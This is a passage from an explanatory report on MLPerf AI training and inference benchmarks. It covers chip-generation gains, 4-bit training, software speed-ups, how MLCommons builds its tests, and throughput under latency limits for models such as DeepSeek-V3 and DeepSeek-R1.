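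Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) showed the reverse effect in v6.0 by shrinking the batch for a small cluster. In its statement in the MLCommons collection, HPE describes three runs of Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of Blackwell Ultra chips. The first took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and then to 50 minutes by also reducing the batch size.

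If the rack used all 72 of its chips, the last run took 3,600 chip-minutes, about a tenth of what CoreWeave's 4,096 chips needed. The two faster runs were in the open division, so they do not compete with the records, and three runs are too few to separate the effects of warm-up and batch size, which may interact. Still, the results suggest that a large share of the chip time in a record run is needed only to finish quickly, so a company with a small cluster can avoid it.

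### Gains from new generations of chip

Nvidia's v6.1 results can be used to compare Vera Rubin with Blackwell Ultra on every benchmark at equal chip counts. Nvidia calculated the figures itself from its closed-division entries.

| Benchmark | Chips in each system | Vera Rubin's gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
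| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4× |

Nvidia advertises the gain as "up to 2x", but 1.5× is more typical. DeepSeek-V3, which gained the most, is also the only comparison that spans many racks. Rojas (2026), in *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, attributes Vera Rubin's lead mainly to faster memory and faster links between chips. That would help explain DeepSeek-V3's larger gain, since it involves heavy traffic between chips. If so, part of the 2× comes from better scaling at 1,024 chips rather than faster calculation within each chip. A comparison at one cluster size cannot separate these two effects.

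The previous step, from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, made training up to 1.6 times as fast at the same scale, according to Nvidia's v6.0 statement. Nvidia's chart comparing the two chips includes entries from both v5.1 and v6.0, so some of the difference may be due to software. Blackwell Ultra's peak speed at 4 bits is 1.5 times Blackwell's per clock cycle, so any gain above that must have another source. Nvidia points to larger memory and a larger power budget. The memory is 1.5 times as large, which reduces communication, as it did on Llama 2 70B. It also means the chips don't have to discard intermediate results to save space and recalculate them later.

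The earlier step from Hopper to Blackwell was larger. On Llama 3.1 405B, the 2,560 Blackwell chips in v5.1 were three times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips in Nvidia's earlier entries. Blackwell had become 1.42 times as fast since v5.0, and dividing out that gain leaves a speed-up of about 2.1× from the change of chip.

A newer chip may be faster without being more efficient, because it may just use more electricity. The British benchmarking company KRAI compared two Hopper products, the GH200 and the H200, in v6.0. On the Llama 2 70B test, the GH200 took 30% to 35% longer than the H200 with the same number of chips. The GH200 drew about 510 watts during training, compared with 700 for the H200, and KRAI thinks this explains most of the difference.

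### AMD and Google at similar scale

AMD's newest chip in v6.0, the MI355X, came close to Nvidia's standard Blackwell server chip, the B200. AMD (2026) reports that it was within 5% on Llama 2 70B and within 6% on Llama 3.1 8B, with both companies training in 4-bit formats. But Nvidia was by then also submitting results on Blackwell Ultra, and Vera Rubin followed five months later. The gap had been similar a year earlier in v5.0, when AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 on fine-tuning. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* concluded from that result that AMD was one generation behind.

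These AMD results come from single servers, so they don't show how performance changes as more servers are added. In the same round, Oracle trained FLUX.1 on 512 of AMD's older MI300X chips. In its announcement, AMD presents this as matching the scale of Nvidia's largest submission, but that is true only for FLUX.1, and AMD compares the number of chips but not the training times.

Google's chips can be compared only approximately. Google (2026) published ten results in v6.1, some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and others on Nvidia chips. One was for the new reinforcement-learning test, in which a model writes code and then learns from how well the code performed. *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that 640 Ironwood TPUs completed the test in 18.02 minutes. Google ran the writing and the learning at the same time, and the chips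 that did the learning spent less than 3% of their time waiting.

Nvidia finished this test in 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Vera Rubin chips. That is about 10,700 chip-minutes, 7% less than Google's 11,500. Google's smaller cluster should have scaled more efficiently, so the gap would probably be wider if the clusters were the same size.

### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Shorter numbers speed up training because they need smaller multiplication circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. NVIDIA states that Blackwell can do twice as many 4-bit operations per clock cycle as 8-bit ones, and Blackwell Ultra three times as many. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to send between chips.

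Four bits can represent only 16 values, but the numbers in a neural network vary enormously in size. Chips therefore store numbers in small blocks, each with its own scale factor. In the usual 4-bit format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.006, the chip can divide every number in the block by a scale factor of 0.001, so that the largest becomes 6, and round the results to the nearest available value. One unusually large number requires a large scale factor for the whole block, and the small numbers in it may all round to zero. Smaller blocks reduce this error because fewer numbers share a scale factor. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers, while MXFP4, the industry format that AMD uses, has blocks of 32.

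Rounding errors can slow learning, so that a model needs more tokens to reach the same quality. According to NVIDIA, the paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* found that the company's NVFP4 format needs significantly fewer tokens than MXFP4 to reach the same accuracy.

Engineers also keep higher precision where errors do the most harm. In v5.1, Nvidia switched to 8 bits for the last few training steps, a technique it calls "healing". It also kept more bits for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia reduced the inputs to attention from 16 bits to 8. This made attention up to 1.3 times as fast, but overall training speed rose only 5% because attention was a small part of the total work.

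The same reasoning explains why 4-bit training falls well short of its peak speed. Suppose a share p of the running time consists of 8-bit multiplications that become twice as fast at 4 bits. The overall gain is then:

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p ÷ 2)

Even if the whole 42% gain on Llama 3.1 405B came from precision, p would be only about 59%. Some of the gain came from software, so p was probably smaller. AMD's results are similar. It introduced 4-bit training on its language-model tests in v6.0, and the MI355X improved by 19% on Llama 2 70B and 13% on Llama 3.1 8B. Those gains also include the effect of seven months of software work.

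Several companies, including Dell and Vultr, still used 8-bit training for their v6.0 entries. The success of 4-bit training in MLPerf is only limited evidence that it would work in a full-length run, because the tests are short and the effects of low precision may appear late in training.

### Software gains on the same chips

Nvidia measured one of the clearest software gains on Blackwell Ultra in the spring of 2026. In three months, its speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip, an increase of 27%. NVIDIA lists the main changes and the gain from most of them:

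| Change | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Removing the ordinary processor from the training loop and merging small operations | more than 8% |
| Better overlap of communication and arithmetic | 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Dividing the model's layers more evenly among groups of chips | 4% |

These gains multiply to about 27%, the same as the total. The match may be partly luck, since Nvidia gives no figure for another change, the move from 16-bit to 8-bit attention. Because of that change, some of the gain Nvidia attributes to software comes from lower precision.

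The change in the first row of the table had a much larger effect on another model, gpt-oss 20B. Normally, an ordinary processor (CPU) sends the accelerator each operation to perform. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens each expert will receive isn't available in advance, so the accelerator had to stop and send that number to the CPU before it could continue. Nvidia rewrote the software so that the accelerator reads the number from its own memory and runs a whole training step without the CPU. Together with the merged operations, this made gpt-oss 20B train 93% faster. A small model's operations finish quickly, so the pauses between them probably took up a larger share of the time.

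A gain of this size is similar to the gain from a new generation of chip, which makes the generations harder to compare. Blackwell Ultra had been in MLPerf for a year by v6.1, and Nvidia's engineers had spent that time tuning its software. Vera Rubin was new, and it is already faster on three benchmarks in Nvidia's unverified reruns with later software. Vera Rubin's gains of 1.4× to 2× may therefore understate how much better the chip is.

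## Why does the record time rise again when a new model enters the benchmark?

The record time rises when MLCommons adds a model that takes more work to train than the previous one. This happened when GPT-3 175B joined the training suite in 2023, and again when Llama 3.1 405B replaced it in 2025. It did not happen in June 2026, when DeepSeek-V3 entered with a record of 2.02 minutes, compared with 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B in the same round. The size of each jump also depends on how many chips the record holders use and how much training MLCommons includes in the test, which covers only a tiny fraction of a real training run. Record times are therefore weak evidence of whether models are outgrowing hardware.

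### The pattern up to 2025

Dina Genkina reported in *AI Model Growth Outpaces Hardware Improvements* (IEEE Spectrum, November 2025) that each new language-model benchmark started with a longer record time than the one before it. Better hardware shortened the time over the following rounds, until the next benchmark raised it again. Genkina concluded that language models had grown faster than the hardware that trains them. David Kanter of MLCommons explained that the benchmarks are meant to be representative, so they have to get harder as the industry's models get harder to train.

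The table shows the main sequence of language models and the first record for each. Nvidia and CoreWeave set the GPT-3 record with a joint entry.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Entered | First record time | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.34 billion | all | v0.7, July 2020 | under 0.5 min | 2,048 or 4,096 TPU v3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | all | v3.0, June 2023 | 10.9 min | 3,584 Hopper |
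| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | v5.0, June 2025 | about 27 min (fastest Blackwell entry) | 2,496 Blackwell |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | v6.0, June 2026 | 2.02 min | 8,192 Blackwell Ultra |

The first three rows fit Genkina's description, and so do the smaller language models. BERT's best time had fallen to 14 seconds by the end of 2021, and its replacement, Llama 3.1 8B, entered in November 2025 at 5.2 minutes.

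However, part of the jump in time from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B came from the use of smaller clusters. MLCommons says that GPT-3 times on the largest systems had improved more than threefold, which puts the last record at 3.6 minutes or less. Llama's time of 27 minutes was at least seven times as long. But Nvidia's largest GPT-3 entry used 11,616 Hopper chips, according to Salvator in *Peak Training*, and the fastest Blackwell entry for Llama used less than a quarter as many chips.

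Comparing chip time on chips of the same generation removes most of this effect. A GPT-3 run of 3.6 minutes on 11,616 Hopper chips takes about 42,000 chip-minutes. NVIDIA reports that 512 Hopper chips needed 269 minutes for the Llama test, or about 138,000 chip-minutes. The new test therefore took at least 3.3 times as much work on the same kind of chip. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because a cluster of 512 chips loses less time to communication than one of 11,616. Most of the remaining rise in the record came from the smaller cluster, though the faster Blackwell chips partly offset it.

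### DeepSeek-V3 breaks the pattern

DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about an eleventh as much arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have the most parameters in the suite and still take much less computation to train.

The v6.0 records for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 both used 8,192 chips, but the DeepSeek-V3 run used a newer type. CoreWeave's results are easier to compare because it ran both models on 4,096 Blackwell Ultra chips. Llama took 9.77 minutes and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.09, so the newer test took a little under a third of the time.

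The other new model in that round shows how poorly record times track model size. MLCommons added gpt-oss 20B, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, for companies with little hardware. Its first record was 7.43 minutes, nearly four times as long as the record for DeepSeek-V3, which has ten times as many active parameters. But the gpt-oss run used 512 chips and the DeepSeek-V3 run used 8,192, so DeepSeek-V3 took more chip-minutes, about 16,500 compared with about 3,800 for gpt-oss.

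### What share of a real training run does the test cover?

An MLPerf run ends when the model reaches its target, so the number of tokens can vary, but NVIDIA's figures allow an estimate. In June 2026, NVIDIA measured 6,338 tokens per second per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell Ultra. In v6.1, 1,024 of these chips finished the test in 8.03 minutes, or 482 seconds:

tokens ≈ 1,024 × 6,338 × 482 ≈ 3.1 billion

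The same calculation for CoreWeave's run on 2,048 chips in v6.0 gives 4.3 billion. The estimates differ because a real cluster's speed depends on its size and software, and because some of the timed period is spent checking the model's quality. MLCommons (2026) requires batches of at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens per step. The test therefore adjusts the model's parameters roughly 50 to 70 times.

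DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the length of the real run as 14.8 trillion tokens, before later stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The ratio is:

3.1 to 4.3 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.02% to 0.03%

The benchmark covers between 1/4,800 and 1/3,400 of the initial training. At the pace of its two-minute run, the record cluster of 8,192 chips would need five to seven days to process all 14.8 trillion tokens.

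Chip time gives a rough check on this ratio. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip, for all stages of training. The 1,024-chip benchmark run took 137 chip-hours, about 1/20,000 as many. The two ratios agree if a Blackwell Ultra chip trains this model a little over four times as fast as an H800. That is plausible given the hardware gains from Hopper to Blackwell and from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, and more than a year of software work.

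The Llama test covers a similarly small share of the full training run. In v5.0, NVIDIA reported up to 1,960 trillion FLOP/s per Blackwell chip on this test, and a run on 512 chips took 121 minutes. That run therefore used at most 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters on about 3 billion tokens. Meta trained the original model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 5,200 times as many.

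In its account of v6.0, NVIDIA overlooks this difference when it says that large clusters can "compress standard multi-month training cycles into a matter of minutes or hours". Only the benchmark takes minutes, and a full training run still takes days or weeks.

### Do record times follow the real cost of training?

Estimating the computing demands of the full training runs shows whether the records rose and fell with them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The three large models compare as follows under the rule of thumb from the first section.

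| Model | Tokens in the full run | Training compute | First record time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 10.9 min |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 27 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.02 min |

The record time rose from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more computation to train, and fell from Llama to DeepSeek-V3, which took less. But training compute grew about 120-fold from GPT-3 to Llama, while the first record time grew only 2.5-fold. Chips improved in the meantime, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. MLCommons did not lengthen the test in proportion to the real training run, which would have made the test unaffordable.

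So the rising records up to 2025 understate how much more computation the models needed. Genkina's conclusion about model growth may well be correct, but it needs evidence from full training runs. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, however, training compute fell, because MLCommons chose an efficient open model that was never among the models that took the most compute to train.

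### How MLCommons sets the starting point and the target

When a test covers so little of a training run, its time depends on where in the run it starts and stops. For GPT-3, a task force at MLCommons trained the model for a while from random parameters and saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters. Submitters then continued training from the checkpoint until the model reached the target, so the test covered an early part of normal training.

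The task force tried the same method for Llama 3.1 405B with a checkpoint trained on 32 billion tokens. The model was still learning too erratically at that point, and the time to reach the target varied too much between runs. The task force decided to start from Meta's finished model instead, but that model had nothing left to learn from the test's training data, a large collection of web text called C4.

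MLCommons solved this by replacing the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Meta's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while the replacement, taken from Mixtral 8x22B, has about 32,000. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up what it has learned about that token. After the change, the numbers refer to different pieces of text, so the model has to relearn its vocabulary. Submitters measure how long this takes. The arithmetic in each step is much the same as in ordinary training, so the test is still a reasonable measure of a computer's speed. However, the number of steps depends on this artificial relearning task, which was not part of Meta's original training.

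The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark also starts from a finished model but uses a different tokenizer, which disrupted how tokens were routed to experts. Some experts received far more tokens than others, which overloads some chips while others wait. In early trials, the load took about half the benchmark run to even out, though this period would be a negligible share of a full training run. MLCommons therefore trained the model for 50 steps with the new tokenizer before saving the starting checkpoint, and the load is now balanced for more than 98% of the timed run.

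The minimum batch size also affects the time. MLCommons found that the model ran efficiently on batches as small as 512 sequences, but set the minimum at 15,360, the largest batch that DeepSeek used in its original training. The higher minimum stops companies from winning with tiny batches that no developer would use at this scale. It probably also makes the test longer, since larger batches generally require more data to reach the same quality.

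The target itself says little about the quality of the model. For language models, MLPerf usually measures quality by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the correct next token:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

The target for DeepSeek-V3 is a loss of 3.6, which is roughly as uncertain as a random choice among 37 tokens (e³·⁶ ≈ 37). For Llama 3.1 8B, which starts from random parameters, MLCommons set the target at 3.3, or about 27 tokens. Both tests use C4 text and the same type of tokenizer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, therefore stops at a worse score than Llama, with 8 billion. With the same model and hardware, a stricter target for DeepSeek-V3 would have produced a longer record time and perhaps preserved Genkina's pattern.

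### Choosing and retiring models

MLCommons tries to pick models that resemble what the industry trains, but practical requirements narrow the choice. Llama 3.1 405B was proposed as a replacement for GPT-3 in July 2024, the month Meta released it. The task force wanted a modern design, since GPT-3 lacked several techniques that had become standard. It also wanted a widely used model, and counted more than 300 million downloads across the Llama family. Every submitter had to be able to download the model legally. Meta's detailed technical paper made it possible to reproduce the training method.

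These last requirements rule out the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not publish their parameters. The task force argued that Llama 3.1 405B was similar to such models in design and scale, but outsiders cannot check this. MLPerf's largest test is therefore based on large open models, which are not always the ones that require the most computation.

The tests also lag behind current models. Llama 3.1 405B appeared in results 11 months after its release, and DeepSeek-V3 about 18 months after its technical report. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, the compute for a frontier model would grow about 11-fold in 18 months. The extreme case is BERT, which Google introduced in 2018 and which stayed in the suite until 2025, by which time MLCommons considered it significantly outdated.

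MLCommons kept BERT for so long partly because a single server could train it. The test based on Llama 3.1 405B required at least 256 chips, which excluded many smaller companies and universities. Llama 3.1 8B gave them a modern test that still ran on one server. It attracted 15% more submissions than BERT had, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*. In the same round, the image generator FLUX.1, with 11.9 billion parameters, replaced Stable Diffusion v2, which was about a tenth of the size.

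Chip makers take part in these decisions. MLCommons (2026) says AMD and Nvidia were two of the three organisations leading the task force for gpt-oss 20B. Chip makers know what their customers train, which helps keep the suite relevant, and they have to reach agreement with competitors. But they also have an interest in tests that their own products run well.

Llama 3.1 405B stayed in the benchmark for only three rounds. NVIDIA's list for v6.1 no longer includes it. DeepSeek-V3 is now the largest model in the suite, and three of the seven tests use mixture-of-experts models. Shriya Rishab, who co-chairs the training working group, said in June 2026 that all the major new generative models of the previous two years had used sparse computation, often as a mixture of experts. The total parameter count of such a model mainly indicates how much memory a computer needs to hold it.

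Sparse models also make it harder for chips to do arithmetic at full speed, so cutting the arithmetic per token does not shorten training by the same factor. By the estimates above, the Llama test requires 8 to 11 times as much arithmetic as the DeepSeek-V3 test, but on CoreWeave's 4,096 chips it took only 3.2 times as long. The chips did roughly a third as many useful operations per second on DeepSeek-V3 as on Llama. Traffic between experts probably accounts for much of this difference, along with differences in precision.

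### The reinforcement-learning test

The new test in v6.1 measures reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use after initial training on text to improve a model at tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answers. The test uses Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

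In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes eight programs. Two pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the two successes more likely and answers like the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the computer has already done the work of writing the answers.

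This makes the workload very different from initial training, in which the text already exists and the computer can process thousands of tokens at once. In this test, the model first has to generate the text one token at a time, so the benchmark measures inference as well as training. NVIDIA submitted results with two different inference packages, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. A system also has to move the updated parameters from the chips that train the model to the chips that generate text, and one group may have to wait for the other.

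Nvidia set the first record for the reinforcement-learning test at 10.44 minutes, on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips. This is longer than the last record for Llama 3.1 405B, but it doesn't by itself show that the cycle has resumed, because the Llama run used eight times as many chips. The Llama run took 57,900 chip-minutes, more than five times the total for the new test, though Vera Rubin's higher speed accounts for some of that difference. On the same number of Vera Rubin chips, DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes, so the reinforcement-learning test took about 2.5 times as long.

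MLCommons chose the length of both tests, and developers can run either stage for as long as they can afford, so the ratio does not mean that reinforcement learning takes more computation than initial training in practice. The addition shows that MLCommons and its members now consider reinforcement learning common enough to test, and that a computer for training models also needs to be good at running them.

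## How fast has inference hardware improved?

Inference throughput per chip has grown quickly in recent rounds of MLPerf, and much of the gain came from software. On the DeepSeek-R1 test, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip produced 1.7 times as many tokens per second in April 2026 as in September 2025 with no limit on waiting time, and 2.8 times as many with a limit. The next chip, Vera Rubin, then nearly doubled throughput. Nvidia also claims a more than tenfold gain per watt, but that figure comes from a test in which a very large model has to answer quickly, which the older system does badly.

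### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chips can process thousands of them together. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In both stages, the chips store intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so they do not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

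The model's parameters sit in the chips' memory, and the chips have to move them to their arithmetic circuits before they can use them. In prefill, one pass over the parameters serves the whole prompt. In decoding, every new token needs another pass. The time for either stage is roughly the longer of two times:

time ≈ max(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that chips can read from their memory. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. With many users, each step uses almost every expert, so the rack has to read nearly all the parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes about 0.87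 milliseconds.

Suppose 100 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and receive a 1,000-token answer. Epoch AI estimates that the rack processes all the prompts in about 0.1 seconds, limited by the speed of its arithmetic circuits. Generating the answers takes about 0.92 seconds, although the arithmetic would take only 0.05, because the circuits spend most of that time waiting for data.

There are two ways to use this idle capacity. Operators can add users, because one pass over the parameters produces a token for each of them. They can also have the circuits read new prompts while other users' answers are being written. Epoch AI's formula for a rack that does both gives these ideal figures:

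| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 940 | 374,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 users, adding more slows the others little. Beyond that, the rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, so new users slow everyone down without increasing total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 users.

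Real systems fall well short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 measured runs of a similar model and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second if every step produced one token.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct guess saves the large model a pass. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple decoding speed, but prefill does not benefit, so total throughput rises only 1.6-fold to 2-fold.

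### The scenarios and the models

The MLPerf Inference suite therefore has to specify how long a user may wait as well as which model to run. It does this through scenarios:

- **Offline:** The system has all the requests from the start and can process them in any order. There is no latency limit, and the score is throughput.
- **Server:** Requests arrive at irregular intervals, as they would from users. The system must produce the first token within a set time and then keep up a minimum rate. The score is the highest throughput at which it still meets both limits.
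- **Interactive:** This works like the server scenario but with tighter limits. For DeepSeek-R1, according to NVIDIA, the minimum token rate is five times as high as in the server scenario, and the time allowed for the first token is 1.3 times shorter.

The limits differ from model to model, so a server result for one model is not comparable with a server result for another.

The first round of MLPerf Inference, in 2019, tested image classifiers, object detectors and a small translation model. The benchmark added Llama 2 70B in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, in September 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, which makes decoding a larger part of the work. The v6.0 round, in April 2026, added more new models than usual. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, lists a model that reads both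 images and text, a video generator, a new recommender, a new object detector and OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B.

The workload has moved far from classifying images and now includes generating video with Wan 2.2. Nvidia's system took 21 seconds to make one video. MLPerf tests this model with a single-stream scenario, which times one request at a time, because a user waits for the whole video rather than a first token. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), the v6.1 round of September 2026 added a test of retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and a test of agents on small devices.

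### Results per chip on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 has the clearest record of progress because Nvidia published per-chip results for it in two consecutive benchmark rounds on the same hardware, the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Nvidia published the same kind of results for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Test | v5.1, September 2025 | v6.0, April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 tokens/s per chip | 9,821 | 1.68× |
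| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |

Since the chips were the same, these gains came from software. DeepSeek-R1 probably gained more because v5.1 was its first round. As in the training suite, such early gains are unlikely to continue at the same pace.

The table also shows that DeepSeek-R1 produces about 30 times as many tokens per chip as Llama 3.1 405B. Like DeepSeek-V3, it needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama, which explains only part of the gap.

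The server latency limits reduced throughput on DeepSeek-R1 by half in v5.1, but by only 18% in v6.0. Software therefore improved the system's ability to meet deadlines more than its maximum output. The server figure is more relevant for a company with customers waiting.

Tighter latency limits still reduce throughput considerably. Nvidia's interactive result for DeepSeek-R1 was 250,634 tokens per second in total, but Nvidia does not say how many chips it used. If it used one 72-chip rack, each chip produced about 3,500 tokens per second, 43% of the server figure and 35% of the offline figure.

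Nvidia's largest system in v6.0 joined four of these racks, with 288 chips in total, and set the offline record of 2.49 million tokens per second. In the server scenario it reached 1.56 million, 62% of its offline rate. Each chip averaged 8,661 tokens per second offline and 5,400 in the server scenario, so the four racks matched the throughput of about 3.5 single racks offline and 2.7 in the server scenario. Inference should lose less throughput per chip than training when an operator adds racks, because each rack can answer its own requests. Some of the loss may come from software differences, since Nebius, the cloud company that achieved the 2.77-fold gain, may have used better settings than the 288-chip entry.

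### Where the software gains came from

NVIDIA attributes the server and offline gains to two changes. Engineers wrote faster versions of the basic operations and merged many of them, as they did for training. They also spread the work of reading prompts more evenly across chips, so that those with short prompts spent less time waiting for those with long ones.

The interactive scenario needed other techniques, because tight limits leave few users to share each pass over the parameters:

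- One group of chips reads prompts and another writes answers. Each group can then use the settings that suit its own task, and a long new prompt does not interrupt answers in progress.
- The system spreads the experts over more chips. Each chip then has fewer parameters to read at each step, so the step is shorter.
- The model predicts up to three extra tokens at a time and checks them together, which is a form of speculative decoding.
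- A router sends each request to the chips that can answer it most cheaply, for example because they already hold part of the conversation in their cache.

Gains from software can be much larger when the starting point is poor. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from the investment firm Wing, reports that AMD's MI355X went from serving the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 to 3,660 in May, after engineers made three changes to an open-source program. A 19-fold gain on unchanged hardware mostly means that the February software used very little of what the chip could do.

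### AMD and Nvidia on the smaller language models

Llama 2 70B has been in the suite longer, and Kanter calls it the most popular test. Some systems improved by 50% on it in the v6.0 round. AMD's MI355X had 3.1 times the server throughput of the older MI325X, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026). That gain reflects both the new chip and software improvements, so it is not directly comparable with Nvidia's 2.77-fold gain on unchanged hardware.

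AMD also compared the MI355X with Nvidia's chips in eight-chip servers. The B200 and B300 are the versions of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra for such servers.

| Test in v6.0 | MI355X throughput relative to B200 | Relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | about 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
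| GPT-OSS-120B, server | 115% | 82% |

On these models, the companies' chips performed similarly, and which was faster depended on the scenario. But AMD did not submit results in v6.0 for DeepSeek-R1, the model on which Nvidia had its best results and for which the links between chips matter more. As The Decoder points out, Google submitted no results for its Ironwood TPU, and Cerebras, which makes chips specialised for inference, did not take part. GPT-OSS-120B has been in only two rounds, too few to show a trend.

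### Vera Rubin and a larger AMD cluster in v6.1

In v6.1, AMD did enter DeepSeek-R1, and its cluster of 512 MI355X chips came first in both the offline and server scenarios. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian trade report, says Nvidia's GB300 entry used 288 chips. AMD therefore needed just over 56% of Nvidia's speed per chip to win. As with the training records, first place depended heavily on the size of the system.

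Nvidia's Vera Rubin appeared for the first time in this round. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a 72-chip Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than GB300 but does not name the scenario. Software improvements since v6.0 had increased performance by up to 1.6 times, so the GB300 used for comparison was faster than the April figures suggest.

We can roughly check the 95% against a later claim from AMD. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports AMD's figure of 21,333 tokens per second per chip for its new MI455X on DeepSeek-R1 offline. AMD says this is up to 30% more than Vera Rubin's published result, which would put Vera Rubin at about 16,400. That is 1.9 times the per-chip figure from Nvidia's 288-chip system in v6.0, but 1.7 times the figure from a single rack. The 95% may therefore come from a comparison with a large GB300 system, which has lower throughput per chip.

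If AMD's figure is right, the best offline result per chip on DeepSeek-R1 rose 3.7-fold in 14 months, from 5,842 to 21,333. Moore's law would give a 1.5-fold rise over the same period. New chips and better software both contributed.

### MLPerf Endpoints

A newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints, tests AI services by sending requests over a network interface, as customers do. Its first results came out in November 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), version 1.0 uses recorded sessions of agents writing code or doing office tasks. During the timed runs, the benchmark checks the model's calls to outside tools against reference answers. A separate programming test checks that faster serving has not made the model worse at solving problems.

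Agents put a different load on hardware from a simple chat because each tool call adds text to the conversation, and the model needs all of that text, called the context, for the next step. In the longer sessions in the Endpoints data, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The KV cache grows with the context. If the chips run out of memory and discard part of the cache, they have to process the text for that part again.

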